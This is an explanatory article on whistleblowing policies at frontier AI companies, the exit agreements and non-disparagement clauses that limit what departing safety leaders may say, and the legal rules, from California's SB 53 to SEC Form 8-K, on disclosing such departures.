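Google DeepMind told the institute that it had a public policy, citing Google's code of conduct, and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. Only staff can read the internal policies. The terms it described were among the most generous in the survey. It appears to have been the only company to claim a full set of deadlines, with a right to go to regulators if it missed them.

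xAI kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). This is a weak reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own staff, and prospective employees might want to read it too. In the later survey, xAI said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law and set no deadlines. Employees could report to a manager, HR, the general counsel or a government authority, but xAI did not list the board. Its compliance or legal department oversaw the process, so xAI had the clearest conflict of interest among the companies that answered.

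Meta is missing from the institute's November 2025 survey and, according to AIWI, had not published its policy by January 2026. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the institute that their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. If true, this would reduce the conflicts described above. But the companies were answering a multiple-choice question about themselves, and no outsider has published a test of their answers.

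### What California requires

SB 53's rules on internal channels apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code requires them to have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports.

An employee can use this process to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger or breach exists. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The transparency rules require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping an evaluation that a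 framework requires could break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless.

The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. It must also inform eligible employees of their rights, for example by posting a permanent notice in the workplace or sending a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges.

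The law gives this process only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test may not qualify. OpenAI sets no such limit on who can use its anonymous line, which AIWI praised.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly briefings or the notice. OpenAI has to provide them anyway and may well do so, but an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect them. The law leaves a good deal open as well. It does not set a deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, specify who should investigate, or give the reporter an appeal. (Its protection for people who report to the government is a separate matter.)

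### A skipped evaluation and a resignation on day 10

Suppose a company has OpenAI's policy. On Monday 11 January 2027, an employee eligible under SB 53 uses the company's anonymous line to report that a team skipped a required evaluation. The head of safety, who is handling the report, resigns on 21 January.

| Date | Day | SB 53 | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Employee reports in good faith | Compliance starts tracking the report |
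| 13 January | 2 | Nothing due | Target for acknowledging a misconduct report |
| 21 January | 10 | Nothing due, but the company's duties continue | No specific rule for replacing the person handling it |
| 10 February | 30 | Nothing due | Update due on a misconduct report |
| 11 February | 31 | First monthly update due, on status and action taken | No further date promised |
| 11 March | 59 | Second monthly update due if the case is still open | No further date promised |
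| 31 March | 79 | End of the first quarter, by which officers and directors must have had a briefing | Escalation to the board's committee at Compliance's discretion |

The company owes the updates, so the resignation does not postpone them. On day 10, Compliance should appoint someone else to handle the report, check that person for conflicts of interest, and tell the reporter about the change through the hotline. If nobody does this, the reporter may not notice until 11 February, when the company must give a progress update.

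The quarterly briefing may come much later. If the company had already briefed its directors on 8 January, it could wait until 30 June, day 170, and still have briefed them once in each quarter. It could release the untested model long before that second briefing. The employee should therefore include any planned launch date in the report, and Compliance should refer the case to the board's committee before that date.

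An employee may have reported a concern to the head of safety, who then resigned. If the employee used the anonymous hotline, Compliance still has a record. But OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in conversation first, which may leave no record. The company might then argue that the employee never used the formal process and that it owed them no monthly update. Anyone who has raised a serious concern with a departing leader should also report it through the hotline before the leader goes, and the leader should include it in the handover list of unresolved risks.

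If the head of safety filed the report, the investigation loses its best witness when they leave on day 10. The law requires the company to update the person who made the report and does not expressly end that duty when the person leaves, but the company could argue that a former employee no longer qualifies. An anonymous reporter who leaves may also lose access to the messages, and the investigator, not knowing who filed the report, will see only that the reporter has stopped replying. Before leaving, the reporter should arrange a way to receive updates from outside the company and ask an independent director to follow the case.

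If the report instead accuses the head of safety of ordering the team to skip the evaluation, the head of safety should never have handled it. Yet SB 53 only excludes accused officers and directors from the quarterly briefings, and a head of safety may be neither. After the resignation, managers may want to close the case because the person responsible has gone. That would settle the disciplinary question, but the investigator still needs to establish whether the model went into use without the evaluation, and someone needs to run the evaluation.

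### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI grades what companies disclose about their whistleblowing systems, not how good the systems are. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to assess it. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many people left the company after reporting a concern.

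AIWI's *AI Companies* covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral. All six reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. The standard is not unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

The grades are a little hard to interpret. AIWI still marked Anthropic "No" at Level 1 in June 2026, six months after Anthropic published its policy. AIWI does not explain why, but it may have considered the policy too narrow. OpenAI's "Yes" is generous, because AIWI lists appeals and guarantees of independence among the things a Level 1 policy might include and found neither in OpenAI's. AIWI is also a campaign group that wants companies to publish their policies. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist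 letter.

The Future of Life Institute assesses the transparency and quality of whistleblowing policies for its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give each company letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. These overall grades cover everything from model testing to governance, so they are a poor guide to whether an employee can safely report a concern. They also predate OpenAI's revised policy. OpenAI had told the institute that it had no specific deadlines, but it introduced deadlines two months later.

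### Do internal channels work?

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting channels. One person who answered its anonymous survey found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation may be unusually worried about reporting. The answers therefore show that some insiders distrust the channels, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

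Their fears have some basis. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may therefore increase the risk, but the figure doesn't establish this because most whistleblowers report internally first. About three-quarters of people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to the commission's 2021 report. To compare the risks, we would need to know what share of people who reported by each route suffered retaliation.

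AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, which seems sensible whichever route is riskier. A lawyer can also help the employee keep a record of the report without taking documents that belong to the company.

The best evidence that internal reporting helps companies comes from other industries. In a 2020 study, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower. In an earlier summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of a reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

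This is a correlation, and firms that encourage reports may be better run in other ways. The data also came from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, so the study covers only its customers. The more important limitation for AI is that the study measured outcomes by fines and lawsuits. Ordinary complaints about harassment or expenses can lead to both, but a skipped evaluation might never produce a lawsuit, or might contribute to a disaster unlike any in the data.

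If an AI company ever publishes the number of reports it receives, a low number could mean that there is little to report or that employees have given up on the channel. Stubben and Welch's results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. To help tell which is true, the company could survey its staff anonymously on whether they know how to report a concern and would be willing to.

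## What a departing leader is free to say

A safety leader who leaves loses access to most internal channels and may want to explain the departure in public instead. How much they can say depends on contracts, some of which they may have signed on their first day. These contracts restrict different things, though people tend to call them all NDAs (non-disclosure agreements).

### Six kinds of restraint

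A confidentiality clause protects a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even true criticism based only on published facts. Some agreements also forbid the departing leader to reveal that the agreement exists.

A company can also use equity to put pressure on former employees. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Staff at a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. The company can therefore threaten to cancel a former employee's vested equity or exclude them from the next sale.

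The last two restraints concern work. During paid notice, often called garden leave, the leader stays on the payroll but does no work. A non-compete clause bars them from joining or starting a rival for a set period after they leave.

The table gives the general position in the United States, with California and Britain where they differ.

| Restraint | What it forbids | What it cannot lawfully forbid | How it looks from outside |
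|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Revealing trade secrets and other non-public information | Reporting a suspected crime to the government in confidence, or telling a lawyer in order to do so | The person speaks only in generalities |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company | Reports to regulators, truthful testimony under legal compulsion and, in California, discussion of unlawful conduct at work | The person comments on other companies but not this one |
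| Hiding the agreement | Saying that the agreement exists | Showing it to a lawyer or a regulator | The person will not say whether they signed anything |
| Conditions on equity | Nothing directly, but speaking or refusing to sign may cost money | Using the equity to punish a legally protected report | Usually invisible |
| Paid notice | Starting another job | Legally protected reports | The person seems inactive, and the official leaving date comes months after the work stopped |
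| Non-compete | Joining or founding a rival | Almost any ordinary move to a rival in California; in Britain, moves that pose no threat to a legitimate business interest | A gap between jobs, or a move outside the industry |

A leader who has signed only a confidentiality clause can say publicly that they no longer trust the company with dangerous models, but cannot publish the test results that changed their mind. A leader who has also signed a non-disparagement clause cannot announce their loss of trust either, even though doing so would reveal no confidential information.

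Outsiders can easily mistake garden leave for unwillingness to talk. Someone on garden leave is still an employee, owes the company a duty of loyalty, and may not be ready to name a new employer. This matters most in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and courts enforce reasonable non-competes. But British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected whistleblowing disclosure.

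### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on that spring's departures, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement.

TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity he risked at about $2 million. In an online discussion that the forum user simeon_c started in the hope of compensating him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so refusing the exit agreement left him free to criticise the company but not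 to reveal its secrets.

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 17 May 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all vested equity.

Vox later published some of the documents. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity, but in two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he could not take part in future sales. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, even though a person who refused to sign might own units worth millions of dollars and have no way to sell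 them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company these powers over equity. He may have signed without reading them closely, but that would still be a concern because the term affected every departing employee. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

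On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The memo also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms (the latter typically forbid poaching staff or customers), according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity after all. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits press coverage with the reversal and says the law offered him little protection.

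The agreement may have been legally weak, because a contract normally has to give each side something new, and departing employees received only equity they had already earned in return for a lifelong promise. One participant in the forum discussion wanted to fund a lawsuit instead of compensating Kokotajlo, since a court victory would help every former employee. But an employee with a week to decide could not know how a court would rule, so the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out.

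OpenAI's reversal did not release people whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees. Obtaining a mutual clause takes bargaining power, so the exception probably affected senior people more than junior ones.

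Outsiders could not easily tell who was free to speak, because the non-disparagement agreement was secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed a public list where former employees could confirm that they were not bound by one. Few had confirmed this by then. A missing name proved little, since the person might be bound, might not have seen the list, or might prefer to stay off it.

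### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the reversal, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo signed it by name. Six others signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn* argued that AI companies held important risk information that governments and the public lacked, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect reports of illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

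They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let people raise concerns with those bodies and the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
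4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an individual employee would judge whether the other processes had failed. The signatories limited it somewhat by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

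European law already contains something similar. In the EU appendix to its current policy, OpenAI recognises that the law may protect public disclosure when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The EU protects only certain kinds of report, so this falls short of what the signatories wanted, but it shows that a legal system can allow public disclosure as a last resort without abolishing trade secrets.

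Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, most of the former employees were more likely held back by confidentiality than by non-disparagement terms, since OpenAI had just released most of its past staff from those terms. Readers cannot check this explanation, because someone with only a general unease could have signed the same letter as someone with damaging secrets.

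### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI insiders also filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a letter of 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that Senator Chuck Grassley's office had obtained the letter from legally protected whistleblowers.

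Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the revised agreements, if OpenAI had revised them. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. The second question is central to the complaint, because an employee who has to ask a company for permission to report it must first identify themselves to the company.

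The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011 and bars anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule, except for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements required employees to waive whistleblower awards.

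Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. Suppose a safety leader believes that a model passed a test only because managers made the test easier, and that the company then misled investors about the result. The company cannot use a contract to stop the leader from telling the SEC. If the leader tells a newspaper the same thing, the rule does not apply, and the company could sue for breach of confidentiality. If nobody misled investors, the leader's safety concern may be serious but fall outside securities law.

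An exit agreement can therefore comply with the rule and still ban public criticism for life. The usual sentence preserving "the right to communicate with government agencies" is worth having, but it doesn't permit a departing leader to give interviews.

### What companies say about these clauses now

Anthropic makes the most specific commitment, in the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about it. It may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

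However, the policy does not define a safety concern. A warning that a model can help someone make a weapon clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a former leader could say that an executive misled colleagues or that the company broke its promises on staffing, although either might best explain a resignation over safety.

Anthropic used to include non-disparagement agreements by default in its severance agreements, which offer extra pay to people who leave. This is a common corporate practice, and it puts much less pressure on a leaver than OpenAI's terms did, because someone who refuses loses a payment they have not yet earned. McCandlish, Anthropic's former Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in an online post that the company had never tied these agreements to vested equity, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. He added that Anthropic would keep its own promises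 under mutual agreements, so the company may be unable to criticise some former employees.

OpenAI's main public commitment on non-disparagement is still the one it made in May 2024. Its January 2026 whistleblowing policy does not mention non-disparagement clauses. In announcing that policy, OpenAI distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security. The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The 2024 commitment covered OpenAI's "standard" exit papers, so a senior person might still agree to a non-disparagement clause in a negotiated separation.

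Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have made a comparable public promise. In their 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, they described how staff could report concerns, but that does not settle what former staff can say in public. A leader leaving either company has to rely on the wording of their contract.

### Ordinary reasons for silence

Many leaders would say little even without a restrictive contract. A leader may be ill, or caring for someone who is, and not want to discuss it. Another may be too tired after years of arguing about launches to start a new argument in public. Leaders may also stay quiet out of loyalty to former colleagues, especially if those colleagues are still trying to fix the problem and would have to deal with the consequences of a public attack.

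A new job or shares in the old company can also discourage criticism. The new employer might be a rival that doesn't want to appear to be using its recruit to attack a competitor, or an outside evaluator that needs the old company's cooperation to test that company's models. A leader who still owns shares would lose money if criticism lowered their value, even if the company could not cancel or restrict them.

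Fear of a lawsuit can keep people quieter than their contracts require. One participant in the discussion about Kokotajlo wrote that people with broad confidentiality agreements often share almost nothing about a company because they do not want to work out what they may legally say. Another, who had signed several such agreements with OpenAI for short projects and events, disagreed that they were a problem. Both may be right, since a safety leader who has seen most of the company's secrets will find it much harder to work out what is allowed than a visitor who heard one talk. Kokotajlo, who had given up more than most to be able to speak, wrote that he was a little scared of media attention.

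A conscientious safety leader may also decide to say nothing in public because the details could cause the kind of harm they took the job to prevent, a reason most executives do not have. A detailed account of why a safeguard failed could help someone get around it, and an example of a model giving dangerous biological advice might contain the advice.

The case of William Saunders shows that an explanation can take months. He resigned on 15 February 2024 from the OpenAI team that Jan Leike co-led and, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, answered "no comment" when asked why. He signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June. On 17 September, Saunders (2024) told a US Senate committee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. Between the "no comment" and the testimony, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement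 obligations, which fits the idea that a contract had kept him quiet. He may also have needed time to think, or found it easier to speak alongside others.

### Separating secrets from criticism

The companies have a good case for confidentiality. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know how the companies train their models, and a departing safety leader may know the weaknesses of every safeguard. If staff expected their internal debates to appear in the press, they might also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave the next safety leader without a record of them. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

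None of this justifies a ban on criticism. The "Right to Warn" letter accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and OpenAI's policy distinguishes raising concerns from revealing secrets. Saunders told the Senate in one sentence why he had resigned, without revealing how any model works. A confidentiality clause already protects secrets, so a non-disparagement clause mainly protects the company's reputation.

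Criticism is harder to separate from confidential information when the critic has to prove it. A claim that the company skipped a test on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, and the best evidence may be a confidential report. If critics leave out all such information, the public gets their conclusions without the evidence, which was Platformer's objection to the letter. The most workable arrangement is probably to let the leader state a general reason publicly and give the evidence in confidence to a regulator or an independent director. The public then has to trust whoever receives the evidence, but someone with authority can check whether the leader's reason is true.

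### Questions to settle before signing

A leaver has the most bargaining power before signing the exit papers. An employment lawyer whom the company has not chosen should read them, along with everything the person signed on joining. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice on a separation agreement, which a seven-day deadline like OpenAI's may only just satisfy. These questions are worth settling in writing:

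1. Which earlier agreements still apply? Refusing the exit papers does not cancel a confidentiality agreement from the first day of work.
2. What does the company offer in return for the signature? Severance pay is usually a new benefit, but vested equity should already belong to the leaver.
3. Can the leaver take part in future share sales on the same terms as other former employees? *OpenAI Exodus* argued in 2024 that OpenAI should promise this unconditionally, because a promise not to cancel equity is worth much less if the owner cannot sell it.
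4. Does the agreement forbid criticism? If it does, does it exempt safety concerns, who decides what counts as one, and when does the ban end?
5. Can the leaver tell a new employer, a journalist or the public that the agreement exists?
6. Does it preserve the right to report to any government agency without telling the company first, and to keep any whistleblower award?
7. Is a non-disparagement clause mutual? If so, can each side still correct a false statement by the other, and can the company still give its board and regulators an honest account of the departure?
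8. When do the work, the employment and any non-compete end, and what can the leaver say publicly in the meantime?
9. Which facts about the leaver's safety work does the company agree are not confidential? A short list, such as the dates of the job, the successor's name and whether the leaver completed a handover, would let the person answer basic questions without calling a lawyer each time.

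## What a company must disclose when a leader leaves

A leader who is free to explain a departure may still prefer not to announce it, and the company often has no duty to do so. In the United States, its duty to disclose depends mainly on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange, but even a listed company rarely has to report that its head of safety has left.

### Private companies

No general US law requires a private company to announce that an executive has left or to explain why. States keep registers of a few officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, but not the head of safety. In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, a company must notify the public register within 14 days when a director leaves its board of directors. The company does not have to give a reason, and most safety leaders do not sit on that board.

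Fraud law applies to private companies when they sell shares, but it mostly punishes misleading statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements, though they can sue over an omission that makes the company's statements misleading. A company that says nothing about a departure therefore faces less legal risk than one that attributes it to family reasons when both sides know there was a dispute.

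A private company can be well known and still file nothing with the SEC. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, all of them made by other companies.

OpenAI is now the only one of the five leading companies that is not publicly listed. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed earlier in 2026, and Anthropic followed in November.

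### What listed companies report

A US-listed company uses Form 8-K to report certain events without waiting for its next quarterly or annual report. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the company generally has four business days, so it must report a Monday event by Friday. The guide also notes that the form does not cover every material event. Each kind of event it covers has its own item, and departures fall under Item 5.02.

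Item 5.02 applies to the principal executive, financial, accounting and operating officers, the president, and anyone who performs similar functions. It also applies to "named executive officers", whose pay the company must disclose individually. These are broadly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executive officers. When any of these officers retires, resigns or loses the position, the company must report the fact and the date, but not the reason. The deadline starts to run when an officer gives notice of a decision to leave, even orally. The SEC's staff also treat a demotion that removes an officer's duties as losing the position, so an internal move can require a report.

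The rules are stricter for directors. If a director resigns because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about the resignation. It must also give the director a copy of its description and a chance to reply, and file any reply within two business days of receiving it. These requirements apply only if an executive officer knows about the disagreement.

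A head of safety usually falls outside Item 5.02. The item does not list the job, and few people who hold it earn enough to be among the named executive officers. Some are not executive officers under the SEC's definition, which covers people who run a principal division or function or make policy for the company. OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, who reports to a vice-president, would probably not qualify as an executive officer if OpenAI were publicly listed.

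A leader who works for a subsidiary is even less likely to be covered. The SEC's guidance on the form (2017) treats changes in directors and principal officers as matters for the listed parent, so Alphabet would not have to report a Google DeepMind safety leader's departure unless that person was also one of Alphabet's own covered officers.

A listed company can voluntarily report a departure under Item 8.01, which has no deadline. If the departure is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, the company generally cannot reassure a large shareholder privately without also informing the public. It may also have to update the risks it describes in its next quarterly report. But management makes the first judgement about materiality, and it may well decide that one safety leader's exit is not material.

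### Anthropic after its public offering

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The company now has to comply with Item 5.02. (Listing also extends the legal protection of whistleblowers, which is a separate matter.)

| Event at Anthropic | Report under Item 5.02? | Reason required? |
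|---|---|---|
| The chief executive leaves | Yes | Only if he also leaves the board over a known disagreement |
| A director resigns over a safety decision | Yes | Yes, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement |
| A director leaves a safety committee but stays on the board | No | No |
| The Responsible Scaling Officer leaves the company | Only if also a covered officer or director | Not for an officer |
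| The Responsible Scaling Officer gives up that role but keeps another senior post | Not normally | No |
| The head of a safety team leaves | Not normally | No |
| A member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust resigns | No | No |

The most useful change is that Anthropic would have to disclose the dispute if a director resigned over a launch and told its chief executive why. This would cover both members of the board's safety and risk committee, who are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic would not have to disclose the dispute if the person who brought the problem to the committee resigned.

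It is less clear whether Anthropic would have to disclose a change of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in 2024, is also Anthropic's chief science officer, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. If he counts as a named executive officer, Anthropic would have to report his departure from the company. But if he handed the safety role to someone else and remained chief science officer, Item 5.02 would probably not apply. Such a handover is realistic, because the role has already passed from one co-founder to another.

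The prospectus gives more detail about who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a company they own together. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace the directors who have that power.

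A co-founder's departure could therefore also affect the founders' special share. Kaplan and McCandlish each have a vote in the founders' company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first, so the loss of one safety leader would not be enough.

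In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, investors should not assume that the trustees would investigate a safety leader's exit, or that they have the expertise to do so.

A company going public must also identify significant employees who are not executive officers in its first prospectus, which can include safety staff. The SEC's rule gives research scientists as an example. But being named in a prospectus does not make a scientist a covered officer under Item 5.02, so the company can present someone to investors as significant and later have no specific duty to report their departure.

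Anthropic would find it hard to argue that safety leadership is irrelevant to its investors. It warns in its prospectus that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and the risk section runs to about 94 pages, as International Business Times reported. An investor could reasonably want to know whether the person managing those risks had left after a dispute. However, warning investors about a risk does not oblige a company to announce every change in the staff who manage it.

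### OpenAI before an offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, but by the end of September Sam Altman had signalled that the offering would not go ahead for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A confidential filing does not subject OpenAI to Form 8-K, and the company can keep its draft private until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

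The company can still announce departures itself. In July it said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on the 24th (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). This gave outsiders about two weeks' notice, whereas the company had not announced Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move the year before.

If OpenAI goes public, it will have to be most careful about disclosing departures during the offering. A prospectus must not be materially misleading when the SEC declares it effective. If it described a safety leader as central to the company's controls and that person resigned the week before it took effect, OpenAI would probably have to amend it. Once listed, OpenAI would have to disclose such a resignation under Item 5.02 only if the leader was a covered officer.

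### What AI law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

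The law does not require the framework to name anyone. If a framework created the post of chief safety officer with a veto over releases, abolishing the post would probably be a material change that the company had to explain. If the officer resigned but the post remained in the framework, the company would have nothing to publish. Companies that assign safety duties to a team or a legal entity have even less to update.

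New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's law, with faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but the Act does not appear to require developers to tell the public when those people leave.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring disclosure when a leader leaves. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define who is responsible for managing, monitoring and overseeing severe risks, and describe this in their frameworks. The code presumes that a company has met this duty if, among other things, an executive who monitors these risks is not also responsible for research or product development. Mia Glaese is very unlikely to be that executive,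 because she is OpenAI's vice-president of both research and safety, but OpenAI may have given the role to someone else.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office each update to their safety frameworks within five business days. The office could therefore learn quickly that a company had merged two safety posts. But the code does not appear to require names, so replacing the person in a post might not require an update. The code is also voluntary. Meta has not signed it and must show by other means that it complies with the underlying law.

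### How the rules treat auditors

Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in accounting. A company whose auditor refuses to approve its accounts might dismiss that auditor and look for one that will. Investors would see a routine change of auditor unless someone told them about the dispute.

Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a listed company must report whether its auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also describe any serious disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the past two financial years and the period since, even if the two sides later settled it. A disagreement is serious enough to report if the auditor would have mentioned it in its audit report had it not been resolved.

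The company must give the auditor a copy of this account no later than the day it files the account. It then asks the auditor for a letter to the SEC stating whether the account is right and, if not, what is wrong with it. It must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, and no later than ten business days after filing its own report. It must also disclose whether it has allowed the old auditor to answer the new one's questions fully. Companies can include most other events in a quarterly report due within four business days, but the SEC's guidance always requires a separate Form 8-K for a change of auditor.

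In Britain, a departing auditor gives its account first. Under the Companies Act 2006, an auditor leaving a listed company, bank or insurer must always send the company a statement of its reasons. An auditor leaving any other company can omit the statement if it leaves at the normal end of its term, or if all its reasons are on a short list of routine ones and there is nothing shareholders or creditors need to know.

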